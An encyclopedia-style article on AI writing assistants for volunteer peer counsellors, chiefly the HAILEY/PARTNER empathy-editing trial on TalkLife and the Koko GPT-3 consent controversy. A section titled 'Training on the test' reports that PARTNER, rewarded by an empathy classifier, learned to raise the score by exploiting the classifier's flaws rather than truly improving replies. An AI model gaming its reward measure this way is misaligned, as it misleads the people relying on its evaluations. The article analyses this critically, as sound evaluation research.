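# AI writing assistants for volunteer peer counsellors on online mental health platforms

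## Volunteer listeners and the tools that help them write

Online peer counsellors are people without a professional licence who offer emotional support by text to strangers in distress. Most are unpaid, and the services that host them also call them listeners or peer supporters. *Which clients should talk to peer counselors?* (2025), a study that pooled expert opinion, presents peer counselling as a partial answer to the shortage of mental health treatment. Most people who need mental health support get no adequate treatment, and peer counsellors can provide some of what treatment offers, such as empathy and the chance to open up.

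An AI writing assistant for peer counsellors is a program that helps the volunteer write replies. The person seeking support never exchanges messages with the program. The volunteer reads the message, looks at whatever the program offers and decides what to send. Designers often cite safety as the reason for this arrangement. In *Helping the Helper*, Hsu, Shah and colleagues (2023) argued that replacing the counsellor with a chatbot carries ethical problems and serious risks for support seekers, and that assisting the counsellor keeps some of the gain in scale while leaving a person in charge. How much control the volunteer has in practice depends on the tool and the service around it.

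### Where volunteers answer

Open communities are the easiest to join. On TalkLife, a peer support app, and in Reddit groups such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, members answer each other's posts. *PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of this support comes from people with little or no training, and that many members who would like to help never reply. *I Said Things I Needed to Hear Myself* (Sim and Choo, 2025) describes the informal groups on Reddit, Discord and similar sites as self-organised and often minimally moderated. A harmful answer can hurt someone before a moderator removes it, but other members can see it and contradict it or write a kinder one underneath.

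On 7 Cups, a support seeker opens an anonymous, private one-to-one chat with a volunteer, and the two can contact each other again afterwards. Hsu and colleagues report that the platform had more than 429,000 trained peer counsellors in July 2024, who supported over a million people a month. Yao, Zhu and Kraut (2022) explain in *Learning to Become a Volunteer Counselor* that confidentiality rules stop volunteers from reading one another's sessions, so novices cannot learn from good examples or have their mistakes corrected by veterans. 7 Cups does not offer crisis care. Its filters detect language about suicide and direct the writer to telephone hotlines, and a volunteer who encounters suicidal thoughts during a chat must pass on a hotline or website and then leave.

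Crisis text lines serve people whom 7 Cups turns away. Crisis Text Line, the largest American one, has trained more than 65,000 US volunteers since 2013, and they have supported over 8 million US conversations, according to its *What We Learned About the Wider Social Benefits*. Many crisis services mix volunteers with professional staff. They use structured protocols and teach listening, de-escalation and risk assessment, though *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) adds that the depth of training and supervision varies widely. Hotline volunteers commonly take a fourteen-hour workshop on suicide intervention. Some lines also use software to scan incoming messages for words that suggest high risk, so that the most urgent cases reach a person first, according to an essay from the Social Science Research Council.

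Platform rules do not reliably separate people in danger from those with milder problems. Of the twenty 7 Cups volunteers whom Yao and colleagues interviewed, eleven had dealt with a suicidal support seeker. Five of them followed the rule about leaving such chats, four adapted it and two objected to it. One objector, who thought he would feel abandoned in that position, stayed and told a woman that everybody has such moments and that it would all be fine. He had broken the rule and played down what she said, and nobody was in a position to tell him. A writing tool designed for conversations about loneliness or exam stress will eventually receive a message like hers.

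### An hour of training, then live conversations

The compulsory course at 7 Cups takes 45 minutes to an hour, or less for anyone who rushes through the multiple-choice tests. It consists of reading material with a test, a practice chat in which the trainee picks replies from a fixed list, and an oath to act with compassion. Another 65 modules are optional. Only four of Yao and colleagues' twenty interviewees had completed any of them, and these were experienced volunteers, more active than most.

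Much of the course comes from motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people work through mixed feelings about a change and leaves the decision with them. *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes what 7 Cups volunteers do in these terms. The counsellor asks open questions to invite the person to say more, and uses reflections to restate something the person has just said. Affirmations are positive or complimentary remarks that may encourage the person. Giving orders and persuading someone without asking first both go against the style. Researchers also use these categories to label what counsellors write, so the categories appear in both the design and the evaluation of the tools.

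Counselling techniques are easier to learn than to use. One interviewee found the modules straightforward until she had to show understanding in a live chat: "Finding the exact words is much harder to grind." Other interviewees met people who answered every prompt with "I don't know", or who accused them of not really wanting to help.

When a conversation gets stuck, volunteers are tempted to give advice, often too early. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Digital Support Effective?*, found that persuading and giving information on a large peer support platform were associated with worse symptoms afterwards, while stressing the person's own autonomy was associated with better ones. Causation could run the other way, since volunteers may well start persuading when a chat is already going badly. Still, the pattern fits what motivational interviewing teaches.

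Time is another difficulty. Text, unlike the telephone, lets a volunteer hold several conversations at once, and also lets a single conversation run on. Nine of the twenty volunteers interviewed had struggled with chats that went on too long, and five of those nine had thought about quitting because of this. One recalled a four-hour session in which she did not know how to say that she needed to eat. Returning support seekers would write whenever they saw that "their" volunteer was online, and twelve of the twenty volunteers regarded the people they helped as friends to some degree, which made it harder to turn them away.

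The work is also emotionally straining. Twelve of the interviewees had used 7 Cups to seek help themselves, and shared experience makes empathy easier but leaves the helper more vulnerable. One volunteer who had survived a sexual assault found that she could not help someone with the same history. Another was still troubled three years after a suicidal woman stopped answering. *Peer Facilitators as Core Co-developers of an Online Peer Encouragement Network (OPEN2chat)* reports that volunteers at U25, a German-language service for young people, found this kind of silence especially frustrating and stressed the importance of support from within the organisation. On 7 Cups, most mentors are themselves volunteers, and one interviewee's contact with hers never went beyond a greeting.

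Volunteer listeners lack feedback on their work. Support seekers on 7 Cups can rate a chat on a five-point scale, but Yao and colleagues found that the volunteers could not see the ratings. They judged their own methods by feel, and the experienced ones were confident in their judgement. Volunteers sometimes got help with wording if others happened to be in the listeners' chat room. When a support seeker stopped replying to one volunteer, listeners there told her what to write, she sent it, and the support seeker replied.

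### What volunteers want from a program

An AI tool could in principle be available to peer counsellors in every conversation. According to Kim and colleagues, *The Practice of Online Peer Counseling and the Potential for AI-Powered Support Tools* (Wang, Bruckman and Yang, 2025) covers how peer counsellors envision such tools and identifies tasks that should stay with human judgement and experience. Sim and Choo interviewed twenty trained peer supporters in Singapore, who saw a use for editable templates, help with tone, scripts for hard moments and conversation summaries, but wanted the relationship itself left to people. In later interviews, reported in *I'm Not Able to Be There for You* (Sim and Choo, 2026), peer supporters would accept a program that helped to structure a reply but did not direct it, and they rejected AI as a substitute in high-risk conversations.

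All of this describes what people say they want, mostly before they have worked a shift with such a tool. It suggests a distinction between phrasing a reply and making judgements about the person seeking support. That distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because choosing the words of a reply often means deciding what the person needs.

### Five kinds of help with one message

A support seeker might write, "I moved here for a job two months ago and I still don't know anyone. My sister keeps telling me to join a gym. I just go home and watch TV." The table shows what five kinds of tool might do with this invented, low-risk message.

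| Kind of tool | What the counsellor sees | What the counsellor still does |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A complete reply: "Two months of coming home to an empty flat sounds lonely, and I can see why 'join a gym' doesn't quite answer it. What are the evenings like for you?" | Sends it, changes it or discards it |
| Suggested edit | The counsellor has typed "That sounds tough. You should try a running club!" The tool strikes out the second sentence and proposes "What do you miss most about where you lived before?" | Writes first, then accepts or rejects the change |
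| Retrieved example | A passage that a colleague once wrote to a student who had changed universities: "Starting again where nobody knows you is tiring. Who did you use to spend your evenings with?" | Decides whether the case is really similar, and adapts the idea |
| Skill hint | "Try a reflection." | Finds all the words |
| Practice with feedback | Nothing during the live chat. In an earlier exercise the counsellor answered a simulated newcomer, and the program commented: "You gave advice before asking how he felt." | Handles the live chat alone |

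Real systems often combine these. PeerPen, the prototype that Kim and colleagues built for a Reddit-like site, offers both drafts and suggested edits. HAILEY, a research tool for TalkLife, proposes edits that make a reply more empathetic. CARE, which Hsu and colleagues built for 7 Cups volunteers, pairs a skill hint with up to three example replies, but only in practice sessions, not in conversations with people in distress. The Vandrevala Foundation's crisis service has gone furthest in live use, with a copilot, a tool in the chat window that writes drafts on request. A Dutch suicide helpline has tested retrieved examples.

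The forms differ most in whether the program or the counsellor goes first. With a draft, the program settles what the reply is about before the counsellor has formed a view, and the counsellor becomes an editor. A suggested edit starts from the counsellor's own attempt, so it can catch premature advice, but it can't help someone who has written nothing. A retrieved example has the advantage that a person once wrote it to another person, but it can mislead when two cases are only superficially alike, and it uses one support seeker's conversation to help another. A skill hint leaves the most to the counsellor, so it may help least at the point where Yao and colleagues' interviewees got stuck.

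Designers hope AI writing assistants will improve wording, reduce strain on volunteers and speed up replies, which matters on helplines with too few staff, but no single form of assistance provides every benefit. In open communities, the greater benefit may be that more people are willing to answer. Kim and colleagues made lowering the effort of composing a reply their first design goal because members hold back when they are unsure how to phrase things or afraid of doing harm. Helping volunteers learn is the hardest aim to combine with the others, because a draft that saves them the struggle for words also removes the practice. Over time, this could lead to deskilling, the loss of unaided skill (or the failure ever to develop it) through routine use of a tool. Earlier research on AI-assisted writing, which Kim and colleagues review, also suggests that heavier assistance can improve the text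 while the writer feels less ownership of it.

### Measuring whether a tool helps

Evaluations of these tools use four main kinds of evidence, some of which come closer than others to showing that the support seeker is better off.

Scoring the text is the least direct way to measure how a reply affects the person who receives it. Human raters or a trained classifier grade the empathy expressed in the wording, or count the motivational interviewing skills used. Classifiers save time, since trained human raters can need up to ten times the length of a session to label it, as Hsu and colleagues point out. But a reply can score well and still sound canned to the recipient. Sim and Choo warn that reflections, paraphrases and open questions can backfire when a supporter repeats them without regard to context, and a program tuned to produce high scores could easily do the same.

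Counsellors' own reports are more direct evidence, because counsellors took part in the conversation. Researchers ask about workload, confidence in the tool and self-efficacy, which is a counsellor's rating of how well they can handle difficult conversations. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026), counsellors who used the Vandrevala copilot reported a lighter mental load and greater efficiency, but also worries about losing skill and relying on the tool too much. Such answers are good evidence about strain but weaker evidence about quality, given how sure of themselves the 7 Cups veterans were with almost no feedback.

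Ratings record the support seeker's own view of the chat, but they are usually optional, so someone who leaves a bad chat in disgust may never give one. A soothing conversation can also earn five stars without changing anything. Return visits are no easier to interpret. One volunteer took them as a good sign but admitted that she could not tell what it meant when someone did not return.

The closest measure is the support seeker's wellbeing some time later, on a standard questionnaire for depression or anxiety. Few studies collect this data. Yang and colleagues did, and reported that the chats had a statistically significant but relatively small effect on both depression and anxiety. If whole conversations have so small an average effect, the added effect of better phrasing must be smaller still, and a trial would need a very large number of participants to detect it. This is probably why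 so much of the research uses only text scores and self-reports. *Metrics for Peer Counseling* (Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2023) sets several measures of success side by side, which is sensible because a tool that raises one need not raise the others. Services have to look for rare harms directly, because one dangerous reply in ten thousand would hardly shift any of these averages.

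## HAILEY: suggested edits for TalkLife supporters

HAILEY suggests more empathic wording to TalkLife supporters. A computer science group led by Tim Althoff at the University of Washington built it with two clinical psychologists and tested it on 300 supporters in 2021. Replies written with it scored about a fifth higher for empathy, but a text score is the least direct kind of evidence, and the group had used much the same score to train the tool. The value of the result therefore depends on how the score works.

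### A score from 0 to 6

In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) took scales that psychologists had developed for face-to-face therapy and adapted them to short written replies. Under their scheme, EPITOME, a reply gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three components, for a total of 0 to 6. The examples below all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

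| Component | Weak (1 point) | Strong (2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction: the supporter's own warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation: an understanding of what the person feels or has gone through | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration: an attempt to learn what the post leaves out | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

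A reply also counts as a strong interpretation if the supporter describes a similar experience of their own. Replies that only give advice or information score zero, as do abusive ones.

Eight freelance workers, whom the researchers trained by telephone, labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from TalkLife and Reddit. Their agreement averaged 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The shared training probably contributed to this, since *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) cites a later comparison in which experts using EPITOME reached only 0.46 on a weighted version of kappa.

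The group then trained a classifier on the labels to score millions of replies. Its accuracy on TalkLife was between 80% and 88%, depending on the component. These figures are less impressive than they sound because about 78% of the labelled TalkLife replies contained no interpretation, so a program that always answered "none" for that component would be right 78% of the time. On macro-F1, a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones, the classifier reached 67% to 74%. It sometimes misclassified "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation, and it confused questions such as "Do you want to talk?" with explorations.

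The classifier also made surprisingly little use of the support seeker's post. When the researchers removed it from the input, macro-F1 on TalkLife fell by at most about four points. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a 2023 study that similarly found that models tend to ignore the support seeker's context in this kind of task. A reply can apparently score well for sounding empathic in general, even if it doesn't suit the support seeker.

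The classifier gave 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife an average of 1.09 points out of 6. Supporters did not improve with practice, and their emotional reactions weakened by 36% over three years. This was the group's main argument for building a tool. They also found that support seekers were 79% more likely to follow a supporter after a reply that scored at least one point, but this is a correlation, and supporters who write warmly may differ in other ways. The signs of appreciation were also inconsistent, since posts with strong explorations drew 47% more replies than posts without any, but 44% fewer likes.

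### How PARTNER learned to edit

HAILEY uses a model called PARTNER, which Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) described in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*. PARTNER is adapted from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards. It takes in the support seeker's post and two sentences of the supporter's reply at a time. It picks one of six options: insert a sentence before, between or after the two, replace either of the two, or stop. Unless it stops, it also writes the new sentence.

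The researchers took replies that contained a highly empathic sentence, deleted that sentence and trained the model to put it back. They created training pairs this way because they had only 180 replies with expert-improved versions, which were too few for training and which they kept for evaluation.

Reinforcement learning came next. The model tries out edits, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes the edits with high rewards more likely. The formula was

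r = 1.0 × r_e + 10 × r_f + 0.1 × r_c + 0.1 × r_m

- r_e is the change in empathy: the classifier's score for the edited reply minus its score for the original.
- r_f is fluency, the average probability per word that a general language model assigns to the edited reply. Garbled sentences get a low value.
- r_c is coherence, an estimate of how likely it is that the new sentence belongs with the sentences around it.
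- r_m is mutual information, which combines how predictable the reply is from the post with how predictable the post is from the reply. "I understand how you feel" could answer almost any post, so it gives little clue to which one it answers and earns less.

The weights are a little misleading. Fluency has a weight of 10, but its value for PARTNER's output was only about 0.14, so it contributed roughly 1.4 points, similar to the typical gain in empathy. Coherence and mutual information mattered much less. Removing either one from training changed the empathy gain by only about 0.03, so PARTNER in effect learned to raise the classifier's score while writing fluent English.

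PARTNER's edits raised the score by 1.64 points on average, compared with 0.75 for the same model before reinforcement learning. Six graduate students in clinical psychology also found its replies more empathic and more specific than those of rival programs. But they preferred rewrites by people with clinical training to PARTNER's in 80% to 90% of comparisons.

### "Don't worry" becomes "It must be a real struggle"

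HAILEY lets supporters apply PARTNER's suggested edits with two buttons. In the researchers' example, a support seeker writes, "My job is becoming more and more stressful with each passing day." The supporter types "Don't worry! I'm there for you." When the supporter clicks a prompt for help above the text box, two suggestions appear. A Replace button swaps "Don't worry!" for "It must be a real struggle!", and an Insert button adds "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. The supporter can accept either suggestion, rewrite it, ignore it or reload for others. PeerPen, the later prototype by Kim and colleagues, has similar buttons.

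The replacement is clearly better. Althoff explained in a radio interview that someone who is already worrying can easily take "don't worry" as a dismissal (DiCarlo, 2023, *UW study looks at how AI can help people…*). In EPITOME's terms, the new sentence is a strong interpretation, very close to "This must be terrifying".

The suggested insertion, "Have you tried talking to your boss?", is more doubtful. Althoff presented it as a way of exploring the other person's feelings, but it is really advice phrased as a question. EPITOME gives no credit for "Try talking to friends", yet the 2020 paper counts asking whether someone has considered meditation as an exploration. A model rewarded for such a score could learn to turn advice into questions. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor would first ask what has made the job so stressful. If the supporter reloads, HAILEY could offer "I know how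 difficult things can be at work" instead, but the supporter would then have to judge which suggestion was better, which is hardest for those who most need the help.

Some participants in the trial also complained that, as one wrote, "the feedback would consistently assume I've been through the same thing." This is probably because the scoring scheme treats a shared experience as strong empathy. The model had no information about whether the supporter had been through that experience, so a supporter who accepted a suggestion without thinking could tell a stranger something untrue.

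### The trial

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported the trial in *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations…*. From April to September 2021, TalkLife members who had just posted a reply saw an invitation to take part. The researchers assigned participants at random, and the final groups had 139 supporters with HAILEY and 161 without it. Each person answered ten real posts from TalkLife's archive, which took about twenty minutes in total. The analysis left out anyone who quit early, so it would miss people who quit because they found the suggestions annoying.

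The work took place on a separate site that resembled TalkLife, and none of the replies went to the people who had written the posts. The researchers used a list of text patterns to remove posts about suicide and self-harm. At least one such post got through because its writer had put spaces between the letters of "cut".

Both groups began with a short lesson on empathy, which explained EPITOME's three components and gave some of the scheme's own examples, including "This must be terrifying". The control group therefore also knew roughly what would earn a high score, which makes the comparison fairer. But the groups did not get identical encouragement, because the researchers strongly recommended that the HAILEY group always check the suggestions, according to instructions reproduced in the paper's 2022 preprint by Sharma, Lin and colleagues.

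The average score was 1.77 out of 6 with HAILEY and 1.48 without it. The 19.6% rise is therefore a difference of 0.29 points, a small effect by the usual conventions (Cohen's d = 0.24, or about a quarter of a standard deviation). The control group's replies scored 0.37 points higher than those the same posts had originally received on TalkLife. Some of that difference may be due to the lesson, and some to the fact that people who volunteer for such a study tend to care about giving support. UW News' *AI can help people be more empathetic about mental health* (2023) described the system as more effective than traditional training, but the trial could not show this, because everyone had the lesson and no group had the tool alone.

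Fifty other TalkLife users compared 1,390 pairs of replies to the same posts. They rated the HAILEY reply more empathic in 46.9% of pairs, the control reply in 37.4%, and the two equal in the rest. Excluding ties, they favoured the HAILEY reply about 56% of the time. The raters agreed moderately well (kappa 0.55).

The statistical tests make both results look more certain than they are. They treat the 3,000 replies as independent, although each supporter wrote ten and one person's replies tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between replies by the same person were 0.3, the test statistic for the automatic score would fall from 5.46 to about 2.8, and that for the human ratings from 4.15 to about 2.2. The usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2, so both results would remain significant, though the human ratings would only narrowly exceed it.

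Supporters who found the task hard appeared to gain most. Among the 91 who said afterwards that writing had been a challenge, the average score was 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without, a difference of 38.9% (d = 0.43). The difference was 11.9% among those who had not found it hard. Because the researchers asked this question at the end, HAILEY could have affected who answered yes, and people who struggled with its help may not be comparable to those who struggled without it. A second comparison avoids this problem because it uses answers given at the start. Among the 95 participants who had said they had no experience of online peer support, scores were 33.7% higher with HAILEY, compared with 12.5% higher among the others. The researchers ran both comparisons after the fact and had not registered the study in advance, but the pattern is plausible and fits what 7 Cups volunteers told Yao and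 colleagues about struggling to find the words.

HAILEY also seemed to help participants sustain their performance. Control participants scored 26% lower on the last five posts than on the first five, while the HAILEY group scored only 5% lower. The suggestions may have made up for fatigue, which would matter on a long shift.

### What supporters did with the suggestions

The researchers could sort 116 of the 139 HAILEY users into clear patterns. Twenty-six never asked for suggestions, seven asked once, 65 asked often and 18 asked every time. Of the 65 frequent users, about two thirds mostly clicked the buttons to insert the suggested text into their replies. Twelve put ideas from the suggestions in their own words, and eleven asked for suggestions but did not use them.

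Only three people always asked for suggestions and always accepted them. Sharma and colleagues concluded that supporters did not rely on the tool too much, but twenty minutes with an unfamiliar program is limited support for that conclusion, because dependence usually develops through routine. A volunteer who handles several chats at once also has more reason to accept edits without thinking than a study participant does.

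Participants who never asked for help scored lowest, averaging 1.13. The researchers take this as a sign that the suggestions could have helped them. But these participants also scored well below the control group, which had no access to suggestions, so they were probably less engaged with the task from the start, a possibility the researchers also raise.

After the ten posts, 69.8% of the HAILEY group said they felt more confident about writing supportive replies, and 63.3% had found the feedback helpful. The confidence figure covers only the group with the tool, who had also just had a lesson in empathy and written ten replies. Either of those could make people feel more capable. Some of their comments do suggest they had learned something. One participant had noticed a habit of offering suggestions without being empathic first.

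Participants flagged 2.9% of the 1,939 sets of suggestions they requested, mostly as irrelevant. The researchers found six cases that needed closer attention, including a suggestion with a term related to self-harm and another that read "It's a bad face." They concluded that such systems can improve replies without raising the risk of harmful ones. The trial was too small to establish that, and it excluded the posts most likely to lead to harm. Even if none of the 1,390 replies from the HAILEY group was harmful, the true rate could be as high as about one in 460.

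### Training on the test

PARTNER was rewarded in training for raising a classifier's score, and the trial then used the same classifier to measure success. A model trained this way will learn whatever raises the score, including how to exploit the classifier's mistakes, so the score can go up without any real improvement.

Two more comparisons in the preprint show this. Sharma and colleagues had raters judge replies that PARTNER produced without a supporter. They also gave thirty other supporters a tool that showed them their EPITOME scores on request but suggested no wording. The table shows these results beside the main ones. The preferences come from more than one set of comparisons, so small differences between them mean little.

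| Source of the replies | Automatic score (0 to 6) | How often raters preferred them |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies on TalkLife | 1.11 | 18.4% |
| Supporters without a tool | 1.48 | 37.4% |
| Supporters with HAILEY | 1.77 | 46.9% |
| PARTNER alone | 2.10 | 48.2% |
| Supporters who could see their scores | 2.24 | 37.9% |

On the automatic measure, PARTNER alone scored 0.33 points higher than supporters using HAILEY, a larger gap than HAILEY's advantage over the control group. Raters, however, saw no significant difference in empathy between PARTNER and the HAILEY users. Supporters who could see their scores did best on the automatic measure, but raters liked their replies about as much as those of people with no tool. These supporters had learned to write for the classifier, though the group was small. The preprint suggests that seeing the score made people focus on it.

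An increase of 0.3 points on this scale is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a reader would notice any difference. The human ratings are better evidence for HAILEY because PARTNER was never trained on them. They show that the benefit was modest but not just an artefact of the classifier. Part of the benefit may come from length, since an inserted sentence makes a reply longer and perhaps makes it seem more caring.

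Another limitation was that the raters did not know the person who had written the post. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared outsiders' ratings with support seekers' reports of how understood and cared for they had felt. Agreement was weak for ordinary raters (a median weighted kappa of 0.33) and weaker for trained experts (0.11). Recruiting TalkLife users rather than clinicians was therefore sensible, but their votes are still a poor substitute for the recipient's opinion.

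### No recipient, and no test without the tool

The researchers did not show the replies to the people who had written the posts because, Althoff told DiCarlo's programme, they first wanted to study whether such a system was safe. This was responsible, but it means the study did not measure whether HAILEY helped or harmed anyone in distress. The case that it benefits support seekers depends on two associations from other research, one between empathic replies and likes or follows on TalkLife, and the other between therapists' empathy and patients' improvement. Both may hold when a supporter feels the empathy but not when the supporter accepted suggested sentences with a click.

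The trial also could not show whether supporters learned anything. When UW News asked whether people had come to rely on the AI or had become more empathic over time, Althoff pointed to their confidence and to how they had used the suggestions, neither of which measures skill. The researchers could have measured it with almost no extra effort by removing the buttons for the last three posts. Without that test, the results are consistent with the tool teaching supporters, merely filling in for them, or even slowly eroding their skills.

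The closest later experiment, reported in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), used AI as a coach. In it, 968 people offered support to a language model that played someone with realistic troubles. Personal feedback on their messages significantly raised the empathy they expressed without making their replies more alike. Participants often reported feeling empathy that they failed to put into words, which supports the idea behind HAILEY that many supporters lack wording rather than goodwill. The experiment does not replicate HAILEY, because the coach gave feedback on how people communicated instead of inserting sentences into a reply to a real person's post.

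### After the trial

It is unclear whether TalkLife ever offered HAILEY to its members. In the trial, 77.7% of the HAILEY group said they would like to see such a system on TalkLife or a similar platform. *Human-AI Collaboration to Encourage Empathic Conversations*, an account by Microsoft, one of the project's funders, quotes TalkLife's chief executive, Jamie Druitt, as saying the research "can be implemented", but mentions no launch. Other services, including the Vandrevala Foundation with its copilot, have since brought AI drafts into live chats.

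Current language models write far more fluently than PARTNER's adapted GPT-2, and readers often rate their replies as more empathic than those of people. PARTNER's difficulty in beating clinical students is therefore no guide to what a tool built today could do. But formulaic replies are still a problem, as they were for PARTNER's designers, who added the mutual information term to discourage stock phrases. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, examined 3,265 replies from six newer models and found that a single sequence of moves, such as validating a feeling and paraphrasing the problem, matched 83% to 90% of them. Replies by people varied more. One templated reply may well comfort a support seeker, but someone who gets five under the same post could start to wonder whether people are writing them.

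EPITOME is also still in use. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) retrained the classifier on the Reddit data to measure whether altering a language model's internal activity made it more empathic. The paper also used a separate language model to rate the replies, a second check that HAILEY's automatic score lacked.

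## Koko: GPT-3 drafts and the dispute over consent

Koko is an American non-profit that passes short anonymous messages between people who need support. In October 2022 it let peer supporters answer with drafts from GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model. About 4,000 support seekers received the resulting replies, whereas no reply in the HAILEY trial reached a person in distress. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris announced the test on Twitter on 6 January 2023, and his thread drew more than eight million views and heavy criticism. Nearly everything known about the test comes from Morris, who began to correct his account the next day.

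### How the drafts worked

A support seeker on the chat platform Discord writes to a bot, which asks multiple-choice questions and then asks for a few sentences describing the problem. The bot passes this description to another user, who can send a short reply, and neither learns who the other is, according to Edwards in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*. Support seekers may get an invitation to help someone else while they wait, so the same people often fill both roles. They have no training comparable to even the short course at 7 Cups.

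Before the test, Koko's bot already suggested openings, such as "I've been there", for supporters to build on. During the test, some supporters could also choose to write "With Koko". GPT-3 then produced a complete reply that the supporter could send, edit or discard, as *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* describes from Morris's demonstration video. Graber-Stiehl (2023) reports that a line above the draft read "I'm just a robot, but here's an idea of how I might respond." Supporters therefore knew that a program had written the draft, but not that the program was GPT-3.

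The recipient's notification read "Someone replied to your post! (written in collaboration with Koko Bot)" and gave no further details, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023).

In the demonstration, someone wrote about struggling to become a better person. GPT-3's draft began with "I hear you", followed by a restatement of the problem and agreement that change is hard, and ended with "But you're not alone." The draft was kind and fluent, and it would have suited many other posts. Gueorguieva and colleagues later found the same pattern of validating and paraphrasing in newer models.

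### Higher ratings, but no data

Morris reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted replies significantly higher than replies people had written alone (p < 0.001), and that response times fell by half, to well under a minute. He told NBC News that he had no official data to share. Koko did not publish a dataset or a method, so outsiders don't know what rating scale it used, how much the ratings differed, how many recipients gave a rating or which supporters chose to use drafts.

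Accounts differ on how many AI-assisted messages Koko's supporters sent. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* puts the number at 30,000. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* gives 30,000 as the number of posts for which Koko offered a draft, and reports that supporters accepted about half of the drafts. The average recipient would have received seven or eight assisted replies by the first account and about four by the second.

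With so many messages, even a very small benefit can produce a low p-value. If there were 15,000 replies of each kind and recipients rated them all, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations would give p < 0.001. HAILEY's effect on its automatic score was also small, but about six times as large as that.

A more serious problem is self-selection. The HAILEY researchers assigned supporters to the tool at random, whereas Koko's supporters chose when to use a draft. Suppose that replies to simple posts averaged 4.2 out of 5 and replies to difficult ones averaged 3.6, with or without a draft. If 70% of the assisted replies went to simple posts, where a stock answer seems good enough, but only 40% of the unassisted ones did, the assisted replies would average 4.02 and the others 3.84, even though the drafts had made no difference.

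Other choices by supporters and recipients could also have raised the drafts' ratings. Supporters who tried the new option may have been more committed than those who typed a few words and moved on. They could also discard bad drafts, which then never received a rating. Recipients who disliked the idea of a bot could skip a labelled reply, so some of the lowest ratings may be missing. Selection could also have lowered the drafts' ratings if supporters used them mainly for posts that were hard to answer. Koko could have settled the matter by offering the option to a random half of supporters and comparing all the replies from each half, whether or not the supporters had used it.

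Koko had already published research on a similar question. In *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications*, Morris, Kouddous and colleagues (2018) described a program that answered support seekers with old replies from peers, and they collected ratings from 37,169 users.

The faster responses are also hard to interpret. People in a hurry may have been more likely to use drafts, and a reply in well under a minute leaves little time to read a post, check a draft and improve it. Morris had described humans as "supervising the AI as needed", but Grohol (2023) points out in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* that Morris did not say how many drafts they had substantially edited.

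### "Once people learned"

Most of the dispute arose from Morris's statement, "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work." Many readers understood it to mean that Koko had concealed the AI from recipients and told them afterwards. The next day Morris wrote that the feature was opt-in and that "everyone knew about the feature" while it was live. He later told Gizmodo that by "people" he had meant himself and his team.

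Some reporters had already accepted the first reading. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) now carries a note that Morris has clarified the details. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that users appeared to have had no warning.

Morris's explanations for ending the test also varied:

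| Occasion | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Twitter thread, 6 January 2023 | It stopped working once people learned of the machine's part, because simulated empathy "feels weird, empty" |
| Statement to Business Insider, 7 January | It "felt like an inauthentic experience" |
| Interview with Vice, January | Over time, he could recognise the replies that supporters had barely edited |
| Interview with Gizmodo, January | The replies were well written but formulaic and "kind of sterile" |
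| Scientific American, later in 2023 | Users could often tell when a bot had written a reply, and disliked such replies once they knew |

The middle three are consistent with each other as the impressions of someone who had read a lot of GPT-3's prose. The last is harder to reconcile with the Gizmodo interview, because the people who disliked the replies are again users. It is a paraphrase in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed*, so the magazine may have misunderstood him.

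These differences matter because people cite the test as evidence that disclosure (telling the support seeker about the AI) spoils a supportive message. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, for example, states that users stopped rating the messages highly once they learned a machine had helped. Morris has produced no ratings that show such a fall. If the messages were labelled from the start, as he maintains, the high ratings came from people who had been shown the label, which is, if anything, evidence against that claim. Experiments that deliberately vary the label provide much better evidence.

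Morris and his critics agree that real support seekers received text from GPT-3, that supporters decided whether to send it, and that no independent ethics board reviewed the test. The wording of the notification comes from Koko's own account, but that account has been consistent since the first clarification, and the critics mostly question whether the notification was adequate. The two sides disagree about whether recipients understood what was happening. Morris says that Koko introduced users to the bot's role when they joined, but he has not shown what that introduction told them about AI-written replies.

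### Did the label inform anyone?

The label "Written in collaboration with Koko Bot" was true, but it could describe very different messages. Regular users knew Koko Bot as the program that asked the questions, delivered the posts and suggested openings like "I've been there", so they could easily conclude that a person had written the reply with one of those openings. They could not tell from the label that a language model might have written every word, or that Koko was trying out something new.

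Koko's description of the service made that conclusion more likely. On its Discord server, Koko promised that it "connects you with real people who truly get you", according to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). A real person did choose each reply, but someone who had read that promise would expect that person to have written it too.

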